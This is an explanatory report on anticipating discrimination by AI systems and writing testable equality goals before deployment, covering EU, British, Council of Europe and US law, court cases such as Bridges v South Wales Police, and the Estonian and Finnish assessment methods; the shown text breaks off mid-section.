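# Anticipating discrimination by AI systems and writing down equality goals before deployment

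## Discrimination by AI systems and the documents meant to prevent it

An AI system discriminates when its predictions, scores or decisions unfairly disadvantage people because of a trait such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. Organisations use these systems to sort job applications, look for benefit fraud, refer patients to specialist care and answer questions from the public. The discrimination is usually unintended. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, Xenidis (2025) traces it to historical data that reflect past prejudice, developers' choices about what to predict and which data to use, models too opaque for outsiders to check, and inadequate testing. Because these systems work quickly and at scale, a single flaw can affect everyone they deal with.

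Governments and research institutes have developed written procedures for catching such flaws before a system goes into use. The people responsible work out whom the system might disadvantage, write down what equal treatment means for that system, and test it against what they wrote. Most of the vocabulary comes from anti-discrimination law.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

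A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Disability is one almost everywhere, but the full list depends on the country and the activity. The British Equality Act of 2010 names nine: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, pregnancy or maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. EU directives cover six. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) explains that all six apply in employment, but that the directives cover only gender and racial or ethnic origin in the sale of goods and services. Countries can protect more characteristics, and French law also forbids discrimination based on economic vulnerability. A team that copies its list from a foreign template may therefore miss a characteristic that is protected in its own country.

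Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as refusing to recruit people of a certain ethnic origin. The close equivalent in US law is "disparate treatment". Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, which is close to "disparate impact" in the US. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, gives the example of a job advertisement for native English speakers only, which puts people of other nationalities at a disadvantage however fluent they are. Indirect discrimination does not require intent, so an organisation is responsible even if it can prove it did not know its AI system discriminated. Indirect discrimination is probably the greater danger for developers, who seldom build ethnic origin into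 a system but often include information that correlates with it.

A gap between groups may be lawful if the organisation can justify it. In 2014 the Dutch non-discrimination authority advised Dazure, an insurer that set life insurance premiums partly by postcode. The case involved no AI, but the same steps would apply to an AI system. The authority found that postcode was neutral on its face, but that using it raised prices, on average, for people with an immigrant background, who in the Netherlands more often have low incomes. It then looked at whether the insurer had a legitimate aim and whether its means were appropriate and necessary. Two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well, and the authority saw no equally practical alternative that would avoid the disadvantage. It concluded that the insurer could lawfully keep using postcodes.

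Postcode was a proxy here, a variable that stands in for another. The Dutch student finance agency DUO relied on a less defensible one. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* reports that between 2012 and 2023 DUO used a risk-profiling system to choose which students to investigate for abuse of the grant for living away from home. The legal news service DataGuidance lists the criteria as type of course, age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses, with a short distance raising the risk score. Ethnic origin was not a criterion, but students with a migration background tend to live nearer their parents, as NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reported, so inspectors checked their homes more often. The education minister apologised. The national statistics office later supplied data on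 students' migration background, which those investigating the discrimination had previously inferred largely from surnames. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that the new data showed more visits to students of non-European descent even where the risk of fraud was low.

Leaving a protected characteristic out of the inputs therefore does not prevent discrimination, even if no single remaining input is a proxy for it. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness as a contextual and multi-valent concept* describes hidden proxies inside a trained model, where several harmless-looking attributes together stand in for a protected one.

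Designers also use proxies deliberately. They often can't directly measure what they want to predict, so they choose a target variable, something they can count, to represent it. Leslie and colleagues retell a case from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others. Hospital administrators wanted a model to find the patients with the greatest health need, and used past healthcare costs to measure need. Patients from racial minorities had lower costs than equally ill patients from the majority, because they had more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and some had reason to distrust the health system. The model therefore gave them lower scores for need, as it would have even with perfectly accurate cost data, and they missed out on specialised care.

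### Three aims that often run together

Non-discrimination means not disadvantaging a group. Equality means reducing a disadvantage that already exists. Inclusion means that people can use the system and have a say in it. Policy documents tend to mention all three together, but the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), addressed to the human rights organisation's 46 member countries, roughly separates them. It calls on governments to secure rights without discrimination, to prevent and compensate for disadvantages, and to help people participate fully, for example through positive action.

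A system can meet one of these aims and miss another. Dazure's premiums passed the legal test for non-discrimination even though poorer customers paid more, because Dutch equal treatment law does not cover income. A company that had adopted equality as an aim would have had to do more. Leslie and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis app that a national health service offers to every registered patient. Even if its diagnoses were equally accurate for all ages, an elderly patient without a smartphone could not use it. That is a failure of inclusion, and quite possibly indirect discrimination.

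The aims also call for different evidence. To check for non-discrimination, a team compares outcomes between groups. To check for equality, it compares the system with the baseline, which is how the decision is made now and how that process treats each group. To check for inclusion, it has to find out who never reached the system, which an analysis of the system's outputs will not reveal.

### Three kinds of harm

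The most familiar harm is being denied an opportunity or resource. The Austrian employment agency built a prototype to predict jobseekers' prospects, so that caseworkers could decide how much support each person should get. Xenidis cites 2020 research showing that the prototype discriminated against single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, among others.

A system can also work less well for one group than for others. If a medical dataset contains few people from a group, a diagnostic model trained on it will tend to make more mistakes about them. This may not show in the overall figures. Of several candidate models, the one with the highest accuracy across all patients may be among the worst for a small group.

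AI systems can also discriminate by producing demeaning or stereotyped output. Leslie and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot, built on a large language model, that gives racist and sexist replies when a customer enters a name typical of certain groups. Even if the customer gets the service, the insult is a harm and can legally amount to harassment.

Researchers often call these allocative, quality-of-service and representational harms. One fault can cause more than one of them. Leslie and colleagues describe a model that identifies patients for cervical screening by age and by a medical record marked "female". It misses transgender men who have changed the sex on their records, so it performs worse for them and deprives them of preventive care.

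### Why the work comes before launch

Before launch, a team can still change the system's purpose, target variable and data, but afterwards it can mostly just adjust thresholds and add human checks. A flawed purpose is the hardest to fix later. Leslie and colleagues discuss a model for children's social care that looks for children at risk. Its output may lead social workers to focus on whether to take a child into care rather than on support that would help the family cope. Equal error rates across ethnic groups would not fix that. The hospital model needed a different target variable and the screening model needed another way to identify eligible patients, and both changes are far easier to make while the system is still being planned.

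Analysing bias early is also cheaper. *Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), a method published by Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, suggests that the best time to analyse bias threats is when an architecture or prototype exists but development has not begun. For a ready-made product, the best time is after the organisation has picked its candidates and before it invests heavily in one. This is practitioners' advice rather than a measurement of money saved, but it fits how software projects generally go. The drawback of starting early is that nobody yet knows much about the system, so Bogdanov and colleagues tell teams to work from designs and plans and leave boxes in the workbook empty.

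The other reason to act before deployment is that nobody has yet been harmed. DUO's system ran for eleven years before it stopped, and the remedies open to people afterwards are weak. Under EU law, a person who complains of discrimination must first present facts that make it likely, but the organisation that runs the system often holds the statistics needed to do so. The EU's Court of Justice held in the Meister case that non-discrimination law generally gives potential victims no right to that information. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that data protection law has since opened another route, at least for automated decisions. Individuals must still discover the problem and pursue it themselves.

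Work before launch will not find every discriminatory effect of an AI system. Public bodies in Great Britain have a legal duty to consider a system's likely effects on people with protected characteristics before going ahead, and to monitor its actual effects afterwards.

### The documents and where they came from

Six kinds of document recur in this field. They overlap, and organisations use the names loosely.

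- An equality impact assessment records how a policy or system is likely to affect people with different protected characteristics, and what the organisation will do about it. A public body usually writes it before adopting the policy. Its readers are the officials who take the decision and, later on, anyone who challenges it.
- A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers a wider set of rights, with non-discrimination among them. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires it of certain deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, before first use. The deployer reports the result to a national supervisory authority.
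- An algorithmic impact assessment deals with one automated system and its likely effects, often through a questionnaire that produces a risk level. In Canada a federal department completes one before it puts an automated decision system into operation, and publishes the result.
- A fairness position statement names the fairness measures that a project team has chosen for a system and gives the reasons. The team writes it in plain language once it has settled on the measures, and publishes it for the people whom the system affects.
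- A bias risk register is the project team's working list of ways the system could go wrong, how likely and how serious each one is, and what the team will do about it. The team starts it during planning and keeps it up to date. In the Estonian version the system's owner is responsible for it, a working group scores each threat, and someone with authority to accept risks on the organisation's behalf signs the final decision.
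- A model card is a short description that a developer publishes alongside a trained model, for people who may want to build on it. It sets out the intended uses and how well the model performs, ideally for each group separately.

The oldest of these documents grew out of equality duties on public bodies. A 1998 law required public authorities in Northern Ireland to have due regard to equality of opportunity and to assess how their policies affected it. Great Britain introduced a race equality duty in 2000, after the inquiry into the police investigation of Stephen Lawrence's murder, and later added duties on disability and gender. The Equality Act 2010 merged these three duties into one.

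The AI documents followed around 2019. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented the model card at a conference in January of that year, and Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in April. The Alan Turing Institute wrote the British government's guidance on AI ethics, which Leslie and colleagues later expanded. In 2021 Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, tried to join the two traditions. In *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, it argued that the coming AI Act should require equality impact assessments before and after deployment, and that outsiders should take part because developers and users should not be the only judges of their own systems. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 instead requires only some deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

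### From "the system will be fair" to a goal that someone can check

An invented example shows what such a document has to contain. A council makes hardship payments to residents who cannot cover rent, food or heating. Caseworkers read the applications in order of arrival, and people wait for weeks. The council plans to buy an AI tool that picks out applications for fast approval, with payment in two days. Caseworkers will read all other applications as before, so the tool refuses nobody.

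The tool can still make people who may be short of food wait longer. Suppose the supplier trains it on past applications that caseworkers approved without requesting further evidence. That target variable is a proxy for "clearly entitled", and perhaps a poor one. Disabled applicants may have incomes made up of several benefits, which caseworkers query more often, and the tool would then learn to pass over applications like theirs.

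The council's first draft reads "the system will be fair". No test result could ever contradict that sentence, so it gives the council no ground for stopping the launch. An equality goal is a written statement of what equal treatment, non-discrimination or inclusion requires of one particular system, with a way to check it. The council might write this one:

> Among applicants entitled to a payment, the tool will pick disabled applicants for fast approval at a rate no more than five percentage points below the rate for other applicants. The council will check this on last year's decided applications and will not launch the tool if it misses the goal.

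Suppose last year's files contain 400 entitled disabled applicants and the tool picks 180 of them, a selection rate of 45%. It picks 864 of the 1,600 other entitled applicants, or 54%. The gap is nine percentage points, so the tool does not launch.

The council would have to defend several choices in that goal. Five points is a judgement and needs a reason. "Entitled" means that a caseworker approved the payment last year. If caseworkers wrongly turned down disabled people with complicated incomes, the calculation leaves those people out and the tool looks better than it is. The goal also covers discrimination against only one group. Residents who could not manage the online form don't appear in last year's files, and the council would need a separate goal, with different data, to count them.

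## Where the law requires an assessment before use

Few laws, if any, would oblige the invented council to write a numerical equality goal. But several require some written work before an AI system is used, or count it in an organisation's favour afterwards. The EU has the most detailed duties, which start in December 2027. Public bodies in Great Britain have long had to consider equality before they act, and in 2020 a court applied that duty to facial recognition. Colorado enacted an assessment duty for businesses in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect.

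| Law | Who must do what | Start | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, examine data for bias and write technical documentation before sale | 2 December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers write a FRIA before first use and report the results | 2 December 2027 | Each member state sets the penalty |
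| Great Britain, Equality Act 2010 | Public bodies consider equality before deciding; in England they choose how to record it | 2011 | A court can rule the decision unlawful |
| Council of Europe recommendation | Governments should introduce impact assessments for providers and deployers | Adopted 4 March 2026 | No sanction |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers document their systems and deployers notify people; no impact assessment | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general can sue, usually after 60 days' notice |
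| California employment regulations | Employers keep records for four years; testing is optional but counts as evidence | 1 October 2025 | Discrimination claims |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or place it on the market, and deployers, which use it. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. An annex to the Act lists these systems by use, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits.

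Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. It must also examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The provider records all this in technical documentation, along with signed test reports and the metrics it used to look for discriminatory effects. Regulators can demand this documentation. The deployer receives only instructions for use, which should describe how well the system performs for particular groups where appropriate.

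Fixing thresholds before testing is close to writing an equality goal. But the provider picks the thresholds, and for most of the uses on the list it also certifies its own compliance. A provider could set a lenient limit on the gap between groups, or set thresholds for overall accuracy and largely ignore differences between groups.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary company that buys a tool to sort job applications doesn't need a FRIA, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list.

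If the invented council were in an EU country, it would almost certainly need one, because its tool helps to decide who gets a public benefit and how soon. Article 27(1) lists six elements. The council might fill them in like this:

1. *The process in which the deployer will use the system.* The tool picks hardship applications for payment within two days, and caseworkers read the rest.
2. *How long and how often the deployer will use it.* On every application, for the two years of the contract.
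3. *The categories of people and groups that its use is likely to affect.* All applicants, and especially disabled people.
4. *The specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has disclosed.* The tool may pass over entitled disabled applicants, who would then wait weeks for money they need for food.
5. *How human oversight will work, following the instructions for use.* A named team can move any application into the fast queue.
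6. *What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints.* A senior officer can suspend the tool, and applicants can ask why they are still waiting.

A council could answer all six in general terms and probably comply with the article's wording. The article doesn't require a deployer to measure the gap between groups, or to name a result that would stop the launch. The deployer must report the results to the national market surveillance authority, but it can then go ahead without anyone's approval. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database.

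The duty applies to the first use of a system. A deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA in a similar case, or on an assessment made by the provider, but it must update the information when any of the six elements changes. If the deployer has already written a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, the FRIA complements that document and need not repeat it.

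Deployers will have to use a standard questionnaire. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, wrote the draft with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and a draft notice explains who has to answer them and when. The Commission also invited deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems. It plans to turn the final version into an online form, much as Canada does for its federal departments' algorithmic impact assessments.

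The Commission presents the form as a way to simplify compliance, so it is partly a response to worries about cost. The EU has also given organisations more time by delaying the duty from the Act's original start date of August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The consequences for a deployer that writes a poor FRIA or none at all are less clear. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed articles, which cover the main duties of providers and the general duties of deployers but do not include Article 27. Each member state has to set its own penalty for breaching Article 27, so the penalty for the same failure could vary widely between countries.

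### Great Britain

Under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, a public authority exercising its functions must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't, and to foster good relations between them. The duty also applies to private companies when they carry out public functions. An authority that buys an AI system cannot transfer the duty to the supplier by contract.

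Due regard requires an authority to consider the likely effects of a decision with an open mind before it commits itself. It may then go ahead despite a disadvantage to some group if it has good reason to and the result is not unlawful discrimination. In England, the authority does not have to write an equality impact assessment. The High Court confirmed this in 2008 in the Brown case, which concerned post office closures and an earlier version of the duty, but it advised authorities to keep records. An authority with no document from the time will struggle to persuade a judge that it considered equality before making the decision. Regulations in Scotland and Wales require public bodies to assess new policies. Scottish bodies must publish the results, and Welsh bodies must do so where the likely impact is substantial.

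The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, issued guidance on AI in public services in 2022. It advises public bodies to start the assessment before they build or buy a system and to continue it while the system is in use. The guidance is advisory, but a court may well ask why an authority ignored it.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

The leading British case on the equality duty and AI began in Cardiff. South Wales Police used a facial recognition system called AFR Locate at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), cameras filmed passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, including suspects, escaped prisoners and people who might need protection. The software deleted images that matched no one on the list. When it found a match, an officer usually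 compared the two pictures and decided whether to approach the person. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them of people who were not on a watchlist.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He sued with support from Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. He argued that the police had breached his privacy and broken data protection law. He also argued that they had breached the equality duty because they had never considered whether the software made more false matches for women and for people from ethnic minorities.

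The High Court rejected the whole claim in 2019. It found "an air of unreality" in the equality complaint and pointed out that the force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, when nobody had suggested that the software might discriminate indirectly.

In August 2020 three appeal judges unanimously disagreed. In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, they accepted that they had no clear evidence of bias in the software, but wrote that treating this as an answer was "to put the cart before the horse". The duty is meant to stop an authority from overlooking information by accident. It "does not require the impossible", but the authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it doesn't yet know about a policy's effects on people of different races and sexes.

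South Wales Police had not taken those steps. The force had never satisfied itself, through its own tests or anyone else's, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a set of slides by a lawyer at Liberty (Goulding, 2021), notes that the force had no access to the manufacturer's information and had done no proper testing. This was partly because the manufacturer regarded its training data as commercially confidential. The judges found the manufacturer's position understandable, but it did not relieve the police of a duty that was theirs alone.

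The force further argued that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that the duty concerns the decision to adopt the system, which a later check cannot correct, and that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The force also cited its own figures on the sex and ethnicity of the people the software had flagged. These could not show whether the software misidentified some groups more often, because the system had deleted everyone else's image, so the force didn't know how many people from each group had passed the cameras. Ten false alerts about black people would be a false positive rate of 10% if 100 black people had passed, and of 0.1% if 10,000 had.

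Bridges also won on two other grounds. The police had left officers too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist, and their data protection impact assessment wrongly assumed that the system did not interfere with the right to privacy. He lost on proportionality, because the court thought the possible benefits were large and the effect on him was small. The Law Gazette reported that the police had breached the equality duty before and during both deployments, and were still breaching it.

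The court only declared that the force had acted unlawfully. It did not fine the force or ban the technology. But the ruling seems to have had some effect, because South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. The laboratory's 2023 report found no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the setting the forces used, but more false matches for black people at looser settings. So whether the system treated people equally depended partly on a setting that an operator could change, which is hard to discover without a test.

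The equality duty does not guarantee any particular outcome, so critics can fairly ask what the paperwork is for. *PSED* (Goudie, 2020) summarises the appeal judges' two reasons for caring about process. Good processes are more likely to lead to better-informed decisions, and they make public authorities accountable whatever the result. The Bridges case is stronger evidence for accountability than for better decisions, because Bridges could not show that the software was biased and would have had no equality case without the duty.

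### The Council of Europe

The preamble to the Council of Europe's recommendation of March 2026 acknowledges that victims struggle to detect and prove discrimination by AI systems, and adds that a system can comply with AI legislation and still discriminate. These points make a reasonable case for compulsory assessments, because if victims often can't detect the harm, the organisation that runs the system has to look for it.

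Under the recommendation, governments should introduce human rights impact assessments that providers and deployers carry out before deployment and repeat during the system's life, with specific attention to equality. Providers and deployers should also record what they did to prevent bias, so that affected people, equality bodies and courts can see it. Governments should consider giving equality bodies the right to test AI systems themselves. These requirements should vary with the level of risk, so a small firm with a harmless tool would have to do less than a welfare agency.

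A less conspicuous paragraph on evidence could matter more to developers. Under it, when someone alleges that a provider or deployer took no measures to prevent bias, governments should apply their existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including rules that shift the burden of proof. The organisation might then have to prove that it did not discriminate, which would be harder without an assessment, even in a country with no regulator to require one.

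The recommendation creates no duty for developers until a national parliament passes a law, and a government that ignores it faces no sanction. It also exempts AI activities that directly concern national security.

### The United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to the FRIA or the British duty. American companies have looked for unintended bias mainly because they could be held liable for disparate impact, the US equivalent of indirect discrimination. Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that liability. That April, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give it low priority. The commission that enforces federal employment discrimination law then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal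 money.

The law has changed less than its enforcement. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and an executive order cannot remove it, so workers can still sue. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general wrote in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the president and federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that public and private organisations remain responsible for making their practices fair. They suggest collecting data, among other measures. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it implies that a company that stops checking for disparate impact because federal agencies have lost interest could still face a state prosecutor or a private lawsuit.

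#### What Colorado dropped

Colorado had planned to require deployers to assess AI systems for discrimination risks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include unlawful unequal impact as well as unequal treatment. A deployer's impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance metrics and planned monitoring. It also had to analyse whether the system posed any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it. The bill addressed discrimination more specifically than Article 27 of the EU Act, and it applied to ordinary private employers.

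To limit the burden on companies, the legislature let one assessment cover several comparable systems and accepted similar assessments written for other laws. The law also rewarded compliance by having courts presume that a company that followed the rules had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The legislature had already postponed it from February to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it on 9 April. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since a presidential order against such laws. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports the department's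 argument that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it compelled developers to discriminate by protected characteristic and also let them discriminate to promote diversity.

The second half of that argument refers to the Act's exception for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or redress past discrimination. The first half presumably depends on the idea that a developer can even out results between groups only by taking race or sex into account. That objection applies more to the duty of care than to the impact assessment, which required a company to look for discrimination and report what it had done.

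On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Seventeen days later the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A comparison of the two texts shows that the new law omits:

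- the duty of developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination;
- the deployer's risk management programme;
- the impact assessment, which deployers would have repeated every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system;
- the deployer's annual review of whether each system was causing discrimination;
- the developer's duty to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had probably discriminated.

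The new law relies on disclosure. Deployers must tell people when they use an automated system in an important decision. If the decision is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations and risks.

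The word "known" matters because the 2024 Act also covered reasonably foreseeable risks and required developers to document how they had evaluated a system for discrimination before selling it. Under the new law, a developer that never tested for bias would seem to have nothing to disclose. The judges in Bridges refused to accept a similar position from South Wales Police.

Companies in Colorado still have a reason to test, because the state's older anti-discrimination law applies to decisions that AI influences. The new law allows courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids contracts that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination onto the other. Compliance with the disclosure rules is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

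#### Enforcement and cost

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, but on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) treated the date as firm. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before enforcing the law if he thinks the violation can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted for less than half a full-time post to implement the law in its first financial year.

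Even this lighter law has drawn objections about cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its detailed rules would cost businesses. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which the Chamber considered too uncertain for companies to plan around. The complaint about missing figures is fair, but it concerns rules that no longer include impact assessments, so dropping the assessments did not settle the argument over cost.

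#### California

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that an employer breaks the state's civil rights law if it uses an automated system that discriminates, including by disparate impact. They don't require the employer to test the system, whereas New York City requires an annual bias audit of some hiring tools. But if a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about the findings. At least on that last point, an employer that found a gap and carried on may be in a worse position than one with no results, so testing helps an employer only if it acts on what it finds.

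Separate privacy regulations require larger businesses in California to write a risk assessment before they use automated technology for significant decisions, and discrimination is among the harms they may consider. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must also let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement, so a firm whose staff properly review each result falls outside them. There is also an exception for tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do a job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exception will need evidence that its tool meets both conditions, which it probably cannot get without testing the tool.

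## Describing the system, its purpose and the people it affects

A team has to agree on what a system is before it can work out how the system might discriminate. In the invented council, the supplier might describe the tool as a model that scores forms, the head of benefits as a way to shorten the queue, and a caseworker as a list that appears on the screen each morning. Each of them would miss risks that the others could point out.

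People using Estonia's 2025 method fill in one shared description in a spreadsheet workbook before they rate any threats. The description consists of an "AI system passport" for the whole system and a "usage scenario" for each job the AI does within it.

### The Estonian passport

Bogdanov and colleagues make the system's owner responsible for the passport, but the owner can delegate the work to a project manager, a technical or legal team, or the contractor. The table shows a workable way to divide this work under their rules.

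| Part | What the team records | Who is likely to know | At the planning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version, deploying organisation | Owner | Fill in |
| Parties | Provider, development partners, main groups of affected people | Owner, with legal help | Fill in and add to later |
| Goals | Direct goals, indirect goals, any metrics | Owner | Fill in |
| Contacts | People who can answer questions later | Project manager | Only those already known |
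| Technical documents | Designs, manuals, test reports | Developer | Perhaps only a vision document |
| Usage scenario, outline | Trigger, input, purpose, output, use of the output | Owner and analyst | At least input, purpose and output |
| Usage scenario, details | Data sources, model, who runs it, earlier tests | Architect and data scientists | Can stay blank |

The version matters because a supplier may replace the model after the assessment, and the old findings may not apply to the new one.

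A direct goal is the task the AI should perform, and an indirect goal is the reason for wanting it done. The council's direct goal is to pick out applications for fast approval, and its indirect goal is to get money to people in hardship sooner. The tool could achieve the first and largely miss the second if it picked only simple applications that caseworkers would have approved quickly anyway.

The affected people include the staff who use the system and the people they use it to make decisions about. The companion *Algorithmic bias risk management guideline* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) adds the people whose data was used to train the model. It also lists the deploying organisation and the developer, because a biased system can damage their reputations. A team would do better to list these two separately, since reputational damage is a different kind of harm from discrimination.

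### Usage scenarios

A usage scenario describes one task, from the event that triggers it to what someone does with the result. Most systems need one to four scenarios, with a separate one for each significant model.

Two systems with the same goal can have quite different scenarios. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an agency that wants to estimate the likelihood of benefit fraud. One design produces a list of suspects, and another gives every client a fraud score. The second design creates records about people whom nobody suspects, and other officials might later use them.

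The team also has to record how people or machines act on the output. An official may weigh it against other information or just confirm it, or the system may carry out the decision by itself. An official who confirms nearly every result adds little protection, so the team should describe what staff will realistically do with several hundred results a week.

Who runs the model is an important technical detail, because a supplier that hosts it as a cloud service may be able to change its behaviour without the deployer noticing. Details of the training data are optional, because a deployer that buys the model may not be able to get them, but it can commission its own tests of the model.

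Teams from three Estonian public-sector projects tried the whole workbook, including the threat ratings, according to the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia's *Report of the Testing the Public ADM Systems in Estonia* (2025). The agency that pays farm subsidies spent 17 to 18 hours assessing a system that helps panels compare applicants' business plans. The foreign ministry and its developers finished a first assessment of a public chatbot in about half a working day, but needed more time to write it up properly. The third team, which assessed a tool that forecasts whether small companies are viable, said the work took a moderate amount of time.

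In two of the three projects, one person did most of the work. Cybernetica wrote the method, and its *Understanding AI bias* recommends a group with legal, technical, societal and managerial views, and treats that variety as more important than having a bias expert. The trials therefore didn't really test the method as its designers intended.

Participants found the workbook most useful once they had settled the system's goals and main uses but could still change the design. Before that, they were unsure what to write. The farm agency had to copy tables by hand because its system used several models. The forecasting team wanted a clearer separation between training data and the data the system receives in use. All three said the exercise brought out risks they had not spelled out before. This evidence comes from three interviews of about an hour each, and the trials did not measure whether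 any of the systems became fairer.

### Whether to build it at all

The Estonian method lets an organisation abandon a system, but the formal decision comes at the end, after the team has rated the threats and looked for remedies. By then people have usually put time and money into the project.

Finland's framework for non-discriminatory AI is mainly for civil servants who plan or buy AI systems. The think tank Demos Helsinki developed it with two universities for the Finnish government in 2022. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Assessment framework for non-discriminatory AI systems*, it covers design, development and deployment. At the design stage, officials examine the system's objectives, their motives for using it, whether they need it, and its likely effects on equality. They answer questions in a spreadsheet, which calculates a risk score.

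The framework also reflects Finnish law, which requires public authorities to promote equality as well as prevent discrimination. A Finnish team would therefore have to consider whether its system could reduce an existing disadvantage. The Estonian workbook focuses on threats, so a team could complete it without doing so.

An official who already wants the system can still conclude that it is needed. One remedy is to compare it with specific alternatives. Suomi.fi, the Finnish state's guidance for developers of public services, advises organisations to assess different technical solutions objectively and to decide who will set the system's objectives. The council could instead hire two more caseworkers, shorten the form, or give fast payment to anyone who already receives a means-tested benefit. The last option is a simple rule that applicants can understand and the council can check without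 training data. If it would reach most of the same people, the case for an AI tool is weak.

The OECD's catalogue lists no uses of the Finnish framework, so there is less evidence about how it works in practice than the small Estonian trials provide. The Finnish framework's order still seems better for this decision, and a team using the Estonian workbook could easily add a line about alternatives under the system's goals.

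### What the system predicts

The choice of target variable can determine whom a system helps, even if everything else about it works well. The best-documented case is the American hospital model mentioned earlier, which used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the model's inputs, scores and target, and to the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers rarely get.

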